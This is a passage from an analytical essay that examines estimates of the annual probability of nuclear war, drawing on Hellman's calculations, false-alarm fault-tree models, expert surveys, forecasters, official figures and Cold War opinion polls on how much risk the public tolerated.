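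The third step has no track record, so Hellman started from the participants' own estimates, which run from 1% to 50%, and raised the bottom of the range to 10%. He discounted the optimism of Bundy and Dillon because they had not known about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes and, in his view, had given too little thought to the battlefield weapons in Cuba. The second reason is weaker, because Bundy did discuss the short-range rockets in November 1962. Using Bundy's 1% instead would reduce the low end of the result from 0.2% to 0.02% a year. The calculation therefore depends on the leaders' memories and cannot be used to check them.

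Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out Berlin, the Middle East and every other possible cause of war. Blackman (2009), in *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*, reports that Hellman also left out nuclear terrorism. These omissions lower the figure, but it could still be too high if he overestimated how dangerous a Cuban crisis would be, so it is a lower bound only if one accepts his inputs.

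He now prefers a simpler argument. A risk of 10% a year is too high to be consistent with the number of years that have passed without nuclear war. A risk of 0.1%, he thinks, is too low, because it would mean present policies could continue for about a thousand years before war became likely. At a rate of one major crisis every 66 years, a thousand years would bring about 15, and at least one would probably end in nuclear war. That leaves 1% as the estimate to the nearest power of ten, which he takes to mean anything from about 0.3% to 3%.

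The upper limit is sound, subject to the dispute about survivorship. The lower limit again depends on how dangerous a crisis is. If each crisis has a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one of 15 does is 79%. At Bundy's figure of 1%, that chance is only 14%, and an annual risk of nuclear war well below 0.1% becomes quite believable.

The estimate can also change depending on which events count as major crises. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, counts two, the Cuban crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, and estimates an 11% chance of nuclear war over 40 years, or about 0.3% a year. Hellman counts only the Cuban crisis. Readers who think the 1983 alarm was never likely to start a war would leave it out, while those who take it seriously might wonder why Graves doesn't count other alarms.

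### False alarms

Four false alarms outside the Cuban crisis recur in this literature. In November 1979 somebody ran a training tape on the live computers of the North American air defence command, NORAD, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false reports of incoming missiles. American newspapers covered both failures within days. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. The incident became public only in the 1990s. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile fired from an American submarine. President Yeltsin spoke about it publicly the next day.

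These dates matter to the question of what people knowingly tolerated. An American who followed the news in 1980 could know that the country's warning system had failed twice in eight months. Only a small Soviet circle could have weighed the 1983 alarm during the Cold War, and the 1995 alarm came after it ended. Public knowledge of American false alarms also shrank, because NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013).

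Their paper estimates how likely such an alarm is to start a war. They call a nuclear war inadvertent if leaders wrongly conclude that they are under attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. They use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

The American procedure had three stages. When one type of sensor detected a possible attack, officers held a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second type also detected it, such as radar after a satellite, they called a Threat Assessment Conference. If they then had high confidence in the warning, they convened a Missile Attack Conference and briefed the president, who had to decide whether to launch. The president could have up to half an hour to decide if the missiles came from another continent, but almost no time if they came from a submarine close to the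 coast.

The published figures cover 1977 to 1983, when the first stage occurred 999 times and the second six times. The third did not occur in those years, and it is not publicly known to have occurred at any other time. Barrett and colleagues class the Soviet alarm of 1983 as equivalent to the second stage and the Russian alarm of 1995 as equivalent to the third. They know of no other occasion when a leader explicitly considered a nuclear response to a warning of attack.

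Their model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that an alarm reaches the leader and the chance that the leader then launches. It treats crises separately because officers may need less evidence to believe a warning during one. The paper takes its estimate of the yearly chance of a crisis from Hellman, with 2% as the most likely value and 6% as the highest. It runs the calculation 10,000 times, drawing new values for the uncertain quantities each time.

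| Assumption about calm periods | Mean annual probability | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would never launch | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of runs produced very high risks. The top of the range is 350 times the bottom in the first case and 5,000 times in the second. Both ranges lie entirely below 8%, the paper's estimate of the highest annual risk compatible with the 37 years without inadvertent war up to 2012, so those years do not narrow either range.

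Much of this spread comes from the last step. No leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability of a launch as equally plausible and then adjust for the recorded cases, following the reasoning behind Laplace's rule. Applied to a single case, such as Yeltsin's, this gives an average chance of one in three that a leader would launch. That number reflects the shortage of cases and would be much the same for almost any leader and any warning. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness of their method may be most obvious here and advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to particular values.

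Their median of 0.9% is close to Hellman's 1%, as they note, but it doesn't confirm his figure. Hellman's estimate covers nuclear war from all causes and theirs covers only false alarms, so if both were right, nearly all the danger would come from false alarms. The two estimates also share an assumption about how often crises occur.

The model may be more useful for comparing policies, since an error that affects every case equally will partly cancel out. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check a warning, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both took their forces off high alert half the time, in a way the other could not detect, the risk would fall by about half. A government could use these results to judge which change would help more, even if it knew little about the current level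 of risk.

### Sixty incidents and no estimate

Baum and colleagues, including two of those authors, later developed a broader model that sets out 14 routes to nuclear war. They also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to such a war, possibly the largest collection of its kind. The incidents include the Cuban crisis, the Petrov alarm, accidents with weapons and tensions with North Korea.

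The routes fall into two groups. In one, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and decides to strike first, perhaps during a conventional war that is going badly. In the other, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun and retaliates. For each group, the model multiplies the rate of dangerous events by the chance that one leads to war, and adds the two results. Tension between states raises both rates and both probabilities, so the total risk in a crisis can rise much faster than any one of them.

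The authors decline to estimate a total with this framework. They write that an estimate at this stage would involve "considerable guesswork" and would probably be quite mistaken, because nobody has established how close each incident came to war, and specialists disagree. The authors cite Patricia Lewis and co-authors, who argue that many incidents came quite close, and Bruno Tertrais, who argues that none since the Second World War has. Some accounts hold that even the captain of the Soviet submarine in the Cuban crisis was never close to launching his torpedo.

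Rough estimates of the annual risk depend heavily on how likely each incident was to lead to nuclear war. Sixty incidents in about 72 years is a little under one a year. If each had on average a 1-in-100 chance of leading to nuclear war, the annual risk was about 0.8%. At 1 in 1,000 it was about 0.08%, and at 1 in 10,000 about 0.008%. A longer list of incidents doesn't resolve this uncertainty. Applying Laplace's rule to 60 incidents without a war gives a 1-in-62 chance of war per incident, or about 1.3% a year, which is nearly the same as applying it to 72 years without a war. The incidents add information only if someone can judge how close each one came to war.

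Hardly anyone has tried to estimate the probability of nuclear war. Baum and colleagues searched the literature and found only nine studies that model or estimate it, five of them published after the Cold War ended. Hellman believed in 2008 that his analysis was the first to put numbers on the failure of deterrence. Baum and colleagues list a few earlier studies, including one from 1983, but these were specialist works. A Cold War citizen could not have looked up the risk, so it is hard to argue that the public had weighed a figure like 1% and found it tolerable.

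### The case that the risk was small

The same near misses can also look reassuring, as tests that the system passed. All of them ended without war, often because somebody checked a warning, refused to act on it or waited for orders. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further and argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war close to zero, because leaders who expect to lose their own country have every reason to be careful, whatever their warning systems show. Scott Sagan, his opponent in a long-running debate, replied that accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation can start a war that no leader would choose.

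Good evidence supports the reassuring view. Of the 999 American alarms between 1977 and 1983, officers resolved 993 at the first stage and the other six at the second. The Barrett model includes a version of this argument. In the model, each false alarm that officers stop is evidence that they can stop the next one, so assuming fewer past alarms raises the estimated chance that each alarm will reach the president. Halving the rate of alarms therefore does not halve the estimated risk. So the number of near misses alone is a poor measure of danger, because a country that reports many may have either a fragile system or a sound one that keeps good records.

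However, nearly all these successes came in calm periods. In peacetime NORAD wanted confirmation from two types of sensor, but Barrett and colleagues explain that it also gave weight to intelligence about how likely an attack was. In a severe crisis, that intelligence could replace the second sensor. NORAD officers also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor before an attack, so during a crisis they could treat an unexplained breakdown as a sign that an attack had begun. A thousand alarms handled well in calm years are therefore weak evidence of how the same officers would have handled one on 27 October 1962.

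Six successes at the second stage are also very few. If each such alarm had had a 39% chance of going through to the president, there would still have been a 5% chance that all six stopped there. Survivorship bias affects near misses as much as years of peace, because whatever the true odds, people can only look back on a list in which every incident ended well.

Waltz's argument explains why leaders drew back each time, which is harder to explain if the higher estimates are right. It is more convincing about deliberate war than about events that depend on a tired officer, a broken machine or a commander who cannot reach his superiors. None of the calculations rules out his conclusion. If the risk was close to zero, the first premise of the benchmark argument fails, and the Cold War is a precedent only for tolerating a very small risk that many people mistook for a large one.

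### What the National Academies concluded

In a 2008 article, Hellman urged leading scientific bodies to estimate the failure rate of deterrence. A member of the committee that eventually took up the question says in a foreword published by Johns Hopkins APL that this proposal led to a study ordered by the US Congress. The committee did not produce that estimate. Its report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), finds "a fundamental lack of direct evidence" about nuclear war. Past near misses and false alerts can provide some statistical information, but experts have to fill the gaps with judgments and assumptions.

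The committee concluded that an estimate of the overall risk "may have little or no policy relevance", particularly if decision makers were unwilling or unable to take its uncertainties into account. It was more hopeful about narrower questions, because working through possible routes to war can expose gaps in the evidence and help officials decide which dangers to reduce first. This fits the Barrett model, which is much more informative about the effect of moving submarines than about the total risk.

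For a second National Academies report, also published in 2023, the committee spent seven months in classified meetings asking how the government assesses these risks. Its example for nuclear war is a recently developed tool at Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. The tool qualitatively rates how diplomatic, informational, military and economic factors affect the risk that deterrence will fail. It draws on a method for reconstructing an adversary's goals and reasoning, which the committee thought had important weaknesses, including too little attention to how each side's actions change the other's. An expanded version, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), repeats the advice that analysts should revise their probabilities as new information arrives, allowing for both false alarms and missed warnings.

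The committee's history suggests that Cold War governments had no more estimates of the risk of nuclear war than the public did. American analysts calculated in great detail how many missile silos an attack would destroy and how many weapons would get through. They used probabilistic methods to study accidents with individual weapons, but few asked how an accident during a crisis might lead to war. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new nuclear missiles in western Europe in response to Soviet ones, while offering to negotiate limits on both. According to the National Academies, officials used various methods to assess what the missiles could do, but the committee knew of no assessment of how much deploying them might change the risk of nuclear war.

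## Estimates by officials, specialists and forecasters

Cold War governments seldom assessed the risk of nuclear war, but some people in and around the American government wrote down a yearly chance of it. Their estimates show how dangerous a few of those who maintained the policy believed it to be. Specialists and forecasters have produced many more estimates since the Cold War.

### Government figures from 1953 to 1983

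*War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (2022) is a list one person compiled from public documents. It puts government estimates at 10% a year in the early 1950s, 0.5% to 2% in the 1960s and 1970s, and 0.1% or less in the 1980s. These figures depend on how the compiler read the documents, which were written for quite different purposes.

The 10% figure comes from Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. It appeared in his 1953 economics journal article on insurance against war damage. Setting a premium requires an estimate of the chance of a loss, so the 10% may have been a working assumption. The years without nuclear war rule out a risk that high for the Cold War as a whole.

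The middle figures come mostly from *The Case for Civil Defense*, a 1972 report by Jack Greene for the Office of Civil Defense, then part of the Army. For 1970, the list gives a median of 0.5% a year and a mean of 1% for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, and a median of 1% and a mean of 2% for the Office of Civil Defense. Both means are twice the medians, so if these are averages of several people's answers, a minority in each body must have thought war much more likely than their colleagues did. The list does not record how many people answered or exactly what they were asked.

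The civil defence officials' estimates were double those of the Joint Chiefs, but neither group was neutral. The civil defence officials had an institutional reason to think war likely, because the case for shelters is stronger if it is. The Joint Chiefs were responsible for deterrence, which gave them reason to trust it.

The figure for the 1980s comes from a 1983 guide by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The compiler cites the guide's definitions along with its pages on nuclear attack, which suggests that FEMA placed nuclear attack in its rarest category of hazard rather than estimating a probability. FEMA also could not have considered the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, which was still secret.

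These numbers are answers to different questions, from an economist, two government bodies and a planning manual, so they don't show that officials grew steadily more confident. No office produced one of the listed estimates near 1%, which comes from spreading the risk in President Kennedy's remark about the Cuban crisis over the whole Cold War.

As far as the compiler knows, none of these figures was ever classified. After 1972 a determined citizen could have found an official estimate of about 1% a year, but only in a research report on civil defence. The benchmark argument requires much wider public knowledge than that.

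### The Lugar survey

The best-known survey of specialists came long after the Cold War. Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 experts on weapons proliferation and national security in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. They included two former defense secretaries and the anti-nuclear physicist Joseph Rotblat. Lugar left out serving administration officials, partly because some of the questions were provocative. He published the respondents' names but not their individual answers.

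*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported a median estimate of 10% for a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years, and a mean of 16.4%. For ten years the median was 20% and the mean 29.2%. The five-year and ten-year averages are consistent with each other, since a steady risk of 16.4% over five years would come to 30% over ten. But individual answers varied widely. Those to the ten-year question ran from 0 to 100%, and Scouras calculates a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points for the 79 people who answered it.

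The survey asked about an attack involving a nuclear explosion, which could be a single bomb. Most respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry one out. The 29% is therefore mainly an estimate of the risk of nuclear terrorism in the years after the attacks of September 2001, and is weak evidence about the risk of full-scale war between states.

Later writers have often missed such distinctions. Lugar wrote that the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack over ten years might be as high as 70%. A 2005 news item from the Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, reported this as a 70% chance of a *nuclear* terrorist act (cited in a catalogue by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2024). The survey also seems to have influenced an official estimate of the risk of nuclear war. According to the compiled list, the Defense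 Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described nuclear war in 2007 as 10 to 100 times less likely than nuclear terrorism. It took the risk of terrorism from a 2005 estimate of 30% in ten years, apparently the mean from Lugar's survey. The resulting range for nuclear war, 0.03% to 0.3% a year, is no more reliable than the survey.

No nuclear attack followed in the next ten years, which is consistent with a forecast of 29%. The respondents' predictions about new nuclear states are a better test. Of the 63 who made 20-year predictions, 46 expected between four and ten more countries to acquire nuclear weapons, and only three expected fewer than two. The only plausible addition over those 20 years was North Korea, which had already announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. As a group, these specialists greatly overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread, and may have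 overestimated the chance of an attack for the same reasons.

Michael Krepon, one of the 85, noticed the pessimism early, writing in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to hold up. He cited the political scientist Richard Betts, who thought that people interested in proliferation were those inclined to worry about it. If so, the results of a survey of specialists partly reflect the kind of person who enters the field. The same may be true of the civil defence officials of 1970.

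Individual specialists disagreed just as much about nuclear terrorism. Scouras lists an estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin of 10% to 20% a year for an attack on an American or European city, and one by the weapons analyst David Albright of less than 1% over ten years. William Perry, a former defense secretary, put the chance of an attack within a decade at 50%. His estimate for nuclear war in the compiled list is roughly 1% a year, so he evidently thought nuclear terrorism was several times more likely.

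### Forecasts since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 prompted more careful estimates. That March, Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, estimated how likely a resident of London was to die in a nuclear attack. They gave a 0.8% chance that a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia would kill at least one person over the following year. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist and former Senate staff member, went through their forecast step by step and gave his own numbers.

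Scoblic argued that a conventional war would almost certainly precede a nuclear one. He gave a 5% chance that NATO and Russia would, within a year, fight a conventional war that killed at least 100 troops, and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Multiplying these gives a 1.25% chance of nuclear war. He based the 25% on his own judgment and an informal canvass of nuclear experts, whose answers varied widely. The 5% was simply the midpoint of a range from zero to 10%.

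| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| A NATO–Russia nuclear exchange kills at least one person within a year | 0.8% | 1.25% |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, an informed resident fails to leave in time | 25% | 70% |
| If so, a person in central London dies | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of death within a year | 0.03% | 0.4% |

The final results differ by a factor of about 16, but the estimates of the probability that nuclear war would begin differ by a factor of only 1.6. Most of the disagreement is about what would happen next. Samotsvety thought the two sides could probably stop before hitting London, which would also give residents time to leave. Scoblic considered this too confident. He pointed out that strategists had argued, with almost no data, about whether anyone could control escalation since the start of the Cold War. He also quoted General John Hyten,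 then head of Strategic Command, who said that an annual nuclear exercise always ended in global nuclear war. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an exercise designed to practise nuclear operations may well end that way whatever would happen in reality.

In January 2024, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, put the chance that somebody would detonate a nuclear weapon as an act of war before 2050 at 29%. If a nuclear attack did kill someone, they put the chance of more than 1,000 detonations by that date at 11%. Together these forecasts imply about a 3% chance of a very large nuclear war before 2050, or roughly 0.1% a year.

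Lloyd's, the London insurance market, reached a similar figure by its own methods. According to the compiled list, Lloyd's estimated in 2018 that a war destroying every principal city in the United States, Russia and China would happen about once in 910 years. The compiler recalls that Lloyd's published the estimate as a public service and does not insure against a third world war.

The table below converts the estimates to a constant annual probability where they cover a longer period.

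| Event | Source of the estimate | Stated chance | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack anywhere, by anyone | Lugar, 2005, mean | 29.2% in 10 years | 3.4% |
| Nuclear attack anywhere, by anyone | Lugar, 2005, median | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
| Any use of a nuclear weapon in war | Metaculus, 2024 | 29% before 2050 | 1.3% |
| Terrorist nuclear explosion | Perry, 2004 | 50% in 10 years | 6.7% |
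| Terrorist nuclear explosion | Albright, 2005 | under 1% in 10 years | under 0.1% |
| Terrorist attack on a US or European city | Garwin, 2007 | 10–20% a year | 10–20% |
| NATO–Russia exchange killing at least one person | Samotsvety, 2022 | 0.8% in a year | 0.8% |
| NATO–Russia exchange killing at least one person | Scoblic, 2022 | 1.25% in a year | 1.25% |
| Nuclear war, scale not stated | Hirshleifer, 1953 | 10% a year | 10% |
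| Nuclear war, scale not stated | Joint Chiefs, 1970, median and mean | 0.5% and 1% a year | 0.5% and 1% |
| Nuclear war, scale not stated | Office of Civil Defense, 1970, median and mean | 1% and 2% a year | 1% and 2% |
| Nuclear war, scale not stated | FEMA, 1983 | 0.1% a year or less | 0.1% or less |
| Destruction of all principal US, Russian and Chinese cities | Lloyd's, 2018 | 1 in 910 a year | 0.11% |
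| More than 1,000 nuclear detonations | Metaculus, 2024 | about 3% before 2050 | 0.1% |

Recent estimates near 1% a year mostly refer to any nuclear use, including one that kills a single person. The two estimates that specify a very large war are about a tenth of that. These estimates describe the world since the Cold War, when arsenals were much smaller, so they don't show that the Joint Chiefs were wrong in 1970. But anyone who quotes 1% a year as the chance of a civilisation-wrecking war needs evidence about escalation as well as the outbreak of war.

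### Why the answers scatter

Some of the variation in the table reflects different events and periods, but the Lugar respondents all answered the same question at about the same time. Scouras reasons that most of them must have been wrong, because the true probability can lie in only one part of the range. One objection is that a probability expresses what a person knows, so well-informed people can reasonably give different answers. That could explain a gap between 10% and 20%, but it is harder to believe that specialists who read much of the same public evidence had good reasons for answers near 0% and near 100%.

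Scouras blames much of the spread on how Lugar collected the answers. Lugar asked only for a number. A well-run expert elicitation, which collects probability judgments from specialists by a set procedure, also controls for known biases and records each person's assumptions, reasoning and uncertainty. Without those records, an unexpected cluster of answers between 50% and 59% remains unexplained. Those respondents may have had reasons to think an attack slightly more likely than not, or they may have meant that they had no idea.

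The survey also asked each person about the whole problem. A specialist on Russian warhead storage may know little about terrorist finances or Pakistani command arrangements, and Scouras doubts that anyone is an expert on everything such a question involves. In *Reflections*, he proposes dividing the problem into smaller questions and putting each to the people who know that part best. Scoblic's exchange with Samotsvety illustrates the benefit on a small scale. It showed that the two sides disagreed mainly about escalation, though it did not settle the risk to London.

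Nobody had applied formal elicitation to the failure of nuclear deterrence when Scouras wrote, and his expectations for it are modest. Experts are poor at judging their own uncertainty, so when asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, they tend to make it too narrow. Even statisticians do this, and a little practice beforehand hardly helps. A good procedure is also limited to what experts know or can work out, which excludes much of what matters here. Scouras still thinks a very wide range would be useful, because it would undermine the confident belief that the risk of global nuclear war is low.

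The Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947, has some of the same faults. Its editors express the danger as minutes to midnight, but Scouras points out that they have never defined the scale, so nobody can tell whether five minutes means twice the risk of ten. The editors may also want to promote arms control or attract attention. The clock has broadly followed the political climate, moving to two minutes in 1953 after both powers tested hydrogen bombs and to 17 minutes in 1991. But it misses short crises such as the Cuban missile crisis, which came during a period when the clock showed the danger falling.

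Hellman argues that an estimate can be useful even if it is accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100. He would find the risk acceptable if deterrence failed once in 100 million years, about as often as an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction hits the Earth. All the dated estimates of war in the table are far higher. The agreement among the estimates is modestly reassuring about the rough size of the risk, but the estimators may share the same intuition. Scouras observes that guesses cluster at 1% and 50%, which is a reason to be suspicious of a figure that so many estimators chose.

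### Whether officials accepted the risk they wrote down

The Joint Chiefs' average estimate of 1% in 1970 is the best evidence that people responsible for nuclear policy had estimated the risk numerically and continued the policy. They kept thousands of weapons ready for use in the years that followed. If they believed the figure, they evidently preferred that policy, with its risk, to what they saw as the alternatives.

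The Joint Chiefs' preference for deterrence does not show that they found the risk acceptable, and the same is true of other supporters of deterrence. The compiled list does not show what the Joint Chiefs thought the risk would be under another policy, so it is unclear from the list whether they accepted a 1% risk or merely saw no way to reduce it.

Greene was also arguing for civil defence, which would save lives if war came. An official who uses a 1% risk to justify building shelters is treating war as a hazard to prepare for, much as a city prepares for floods. That is closer to tolerating the risk, in the Health and Safety Executive's sense, than to accepting it. Civil defence officials also could not change the policy that created the danger. The list does not indicate that their figure, or the Joint Chiefs', ever reached a president.

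Later official numbers are so scarce that the compiler sometimes has to derive them. A Coast Guard assessment scored the annual risk from a state attacking through American ports and waterways at 1,647 points, and the risk from the transfer of weapons of mass destruction at 34,220, assuming equally severe consequences. A related assessment put the chance of a transfer at 5% a year. The compiler multiplies this by the ratio of the two scores to get 0.24% a year for an attack by a state. Probably no one at the Coast Guard considered that figure and decided it was tolerable.

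The compiler also infers official beliefs from spending. American spending on strategic forces fell from 0.66% of national output in 1970 to 0.08% in 2022. The compiler treats this and similar declines as an implicit judgment that the risk has fallen to between 5% and 20% of its Cold War level. This revealed-preference argument is weak, because governments can also spend less when weapons become cheaper to maintain, treaties limit them or other programmes have stronger supporters. Spending more on nuclear forces also need not make war less likely.

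The US government has been more willing to estimate the risk from terrorists than the risk from its own policy of deterrence. The president's budget includes the expected cost of a terrorism insurance programme, from which one can calculate an annual chance of a catastrophic terrorist attack of about 0.3% for 2022. The classified estimates of nuclear attack in the government's Strategic National Risk Assessment cover only attacks by terrorists.

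Scouras attributes the lack of an assessment of deterrence mainly to bureaucracy. No agency, including the Defense and State Departments, is responsible for the question. He thinks a thorough study might cost $10 million, which is trivial for the government as a whole but a large share of many agencies' discretionary research money. An official who commissioned one would risk criticism for exceeding the agency's remit, while nobody's career would suffer from ignoring the question. Political leaders tend to trust their own intuition, and they can't be sure what an independent study will find.

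Scouras also considers the argument that officials are better off not knowing the risk, because a finding that it was unacceptably high could undermine deterrence when there was no practical alternative. He calls this "not irrational", but replies that a government could look for a less risky form of deterrence. Officials who avoid an estimate for this reason may tolerate the risk, but they have not knowingly accepted any particular level of it, such as 1% a year.

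## Opinion polls, protest and arms control

The few official estimates of the risk of nuclear war hardly reached the public, but pollsters had been asking people about nuclear weapons since 1945. Their surveys give a fair idea of how likely people thought a nuclear war was and what they would have risked one for. Marches, votes and treaties show how some of them tried to refuse the risk. Almost all of this evidence comes from democracies, and most of it from the United States, because independent pollsters could not ask Soviet citizens such questions.

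### How likely people thought war was

Between 1950 and 1965, Gallup asked Americans 21 times, with small changes of wording, whether "we are likely to get into another world war" within five years. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reprints the results, six of which appear below.

| Date | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| December 1954 | 50% | 31% | 19% |
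| August 1959 | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| September 1961 | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| April 1963 | 24% | 58% | 18% |
| June 1965 | 34% | 53% | 12% |

The high figures came during the Korean War and the Berlin crisis of 1961. Most people assumed that a world war would be nuclear. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that, in surveys since 1946, between 63% and 79% of Americans had expected any major war to be nuclear.

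These percentages show how many people called a war "likely" but not how likely they thought it was, which could be a 51% chance or a 95% chance. A few researchers did ask for a probability. Fiske cites two local surveys from the early 1980s in which people in Pittsburgh gave an average chance of one in three that a nuclear war would happen in their lifetimes, and people in Chicago gave one in two. For someone with 40 years left to live, those answers imply a yearly risk of about 1% in Pittsburgh and 1.7% in Chicago.

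That is very close to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's written estimate from 1970. Some of the agreement is probably luck, but citizens who guessed about as high as the officials did are unlikely to have thought the danger negligible.

*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, an economics paper, reports that 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%. A 50% chance over ten years is 6.7% a year, several times the Joint Chiefs' figure. These results seem to conflict with Fiske's conclusion that the average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. Perhaps some who answered 50% meant only that they had no idea, as Scouras suspected of some specialists in the Lugar survey.

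Public fear was also a poor guide to when the danger was greatest. In June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, 37% of Americans saw "much danger" of world war, down from 49% a year earlier. In April 1963, only 5% told Gallup they expected a world war in the next year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. People may have been right to relax, since both leaders had just backed away from a war, but they were judging from a crisis that had ended well and did not know about the incidents that both governments had kept secret.

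People understood better what a war would do to them, at least from the 1960s. In 1951, 42% still told Gallup they would feel safe in an atomic war. After the Cuban crisis, Gallup found that 52% rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor and only 5% as very good. By the early 1980s, about 70% rated them as poor. *Public mood*, a 1984 article in Foreign Affairs, reports that Americans had come to believe that nobody could win or survive a nuclear exchange.

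The public knew that the risk of nuclear war was serious but knew little that would have helped it judge whether a different policy would be safer. Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, thought it was high time, more than 36 years into the nuclear age, that people learned what a thermal pulse and a blast wave were. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a doctoral thesis based on more than 500 opinion surveys, found that awareness of nuclear issues was extremely high but detailed knowledge was extremely low. About twice as many people knew about the weapons as about the negotiations to limit them.

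### Daily life under the threat

Smith found that people were much further from panic during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than popular accounts suggest. The evidence comes from a National Opinion Research Center survey that interviewed residents of two Illinois communities that spring and 547 of them again during and just after the crisis. In the second interviews, 65% had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week, up from 28% in the spring. Yet only 11.5% had done anything differently because of Cuba, and 4% had done anything for their own safety. Slightly more people called themselves very happy than in the spring, although there was also more drinking.

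The interviews ran from 27 October, one of the worst days of the crisis, to 4 November, so many respondents were looking back on it when it seemed to be over. Residents of small Illinois towns may also have felt less exposed than people in Washington. Even so, most people went to work as usual soon after hearing their president speak of worldwide nuclear war.

The same was true in quieter years. In 1954 a poll of 6,500 Americans directed by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer found that only 8% worried most about war and other world problems, The Harvard Crimson reported. Three decades later Fiske reviewed the evidence on what people did about nuclear war and concluded that "most people do nothing." Most did not write to their representatives, join organisations or sign petitions.

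Fiske compares the average citizen to a friend with cancer who had about a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend believed nothing she did would change the odds, seldom worried, and went on with her life. Some people called her brave and others said she was in denial, but nobody would have said she had accepted the cancer in return for something. She was calm because she had no way to escape the risk, and it would have been a mistake to infer that she found it tolerable.

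Some evidence suggests that people quietly adjusted to the risk. *Diminished Expectations* used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 and found that the more likely a person thought nuclear war was, the less likely that person was to be saving money. People who doubt there will be a future have less reason to save for it. The finding is only a correlation, and gloomy people may save less for other reasons. But if fear of war did reduce saving, the risk left people worse off every year, even though no war came.

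### What people would have risked a war for

The poll that best supports the idea that people willingly accepted the risk of nuclear war dates from the Berlin crisis. According to *Better Dead Than Red*, an online history of civil defence, 82% of Americans in 1961 preferred a nuclear war to communism. In a Gallup poll reported by Time, only 21% of Britons chose nuclear war, while 31% chose to be "Red" and 48% refused to answer.

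Britons had reason to be less willing. Britain was small, crowded and within easy range of Soviet bombers and missiles, and only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out war. The question also forced a choice that few people expected to face. Time called it "loaded" and gave the wording as "Would you rather be Red than dead?", though that may be a paraphrase. On the dispute then under way, only one Briton in eight thought Berlin was worth a nuclear war, and 81% put their faith in a summit meeting.

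Americans were also more cautious about a particular war than about war in principle. In September 1962 Gallup asked whether sending troops to overthrow Castro was likely to cause an all-out war with Russia, and 51% said it was. Only 19% of them wanted to invade, compared with 36% of those who thought all-out war unlikely. So about one American in ten favoured an invasion despite thinking it would probably lead to all-out war. A communist Cuba was a much smaller threat than communist rule at home, so these answers don't contradict the 82%. But they suggest that the larger figure measured loyalty as much as a considered willingness to die. A month later most of Kennedy's advisers favoured an attack that the public had opposed by 61% to 23%.

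The public approved one serious nuclear risk soon after learning of it. Within hours of Kennedy's address on 22 October, Gallup interviewed 553 adults who had heard it, and 84% approved of the blockade. But Kennedy had already made the decision and had not told them the odds. People also tend to rally behind a president in a crisis, and his general approval rating rose from 61% to 74% by mid-November. Still, the respondents had heard a plain warning of nuclear war and supported the blockade anyway, which is some evidence that they were willing to tolerate the risk.

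In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined a Soviet attack on western Europe that spared the United States. He asked Americans how many of their own people's deaths they would accept to honour the promise to retaliate. Most first said that no threat would stop the United States from keeping its word. After about 15 minutes of discussion, they generally gave answers between 10 million and 60 million, with many near the higher figure, which was about a third of the population. No serious person he spoke to thought retaliation was justified if it would kill more than half of all Americans.

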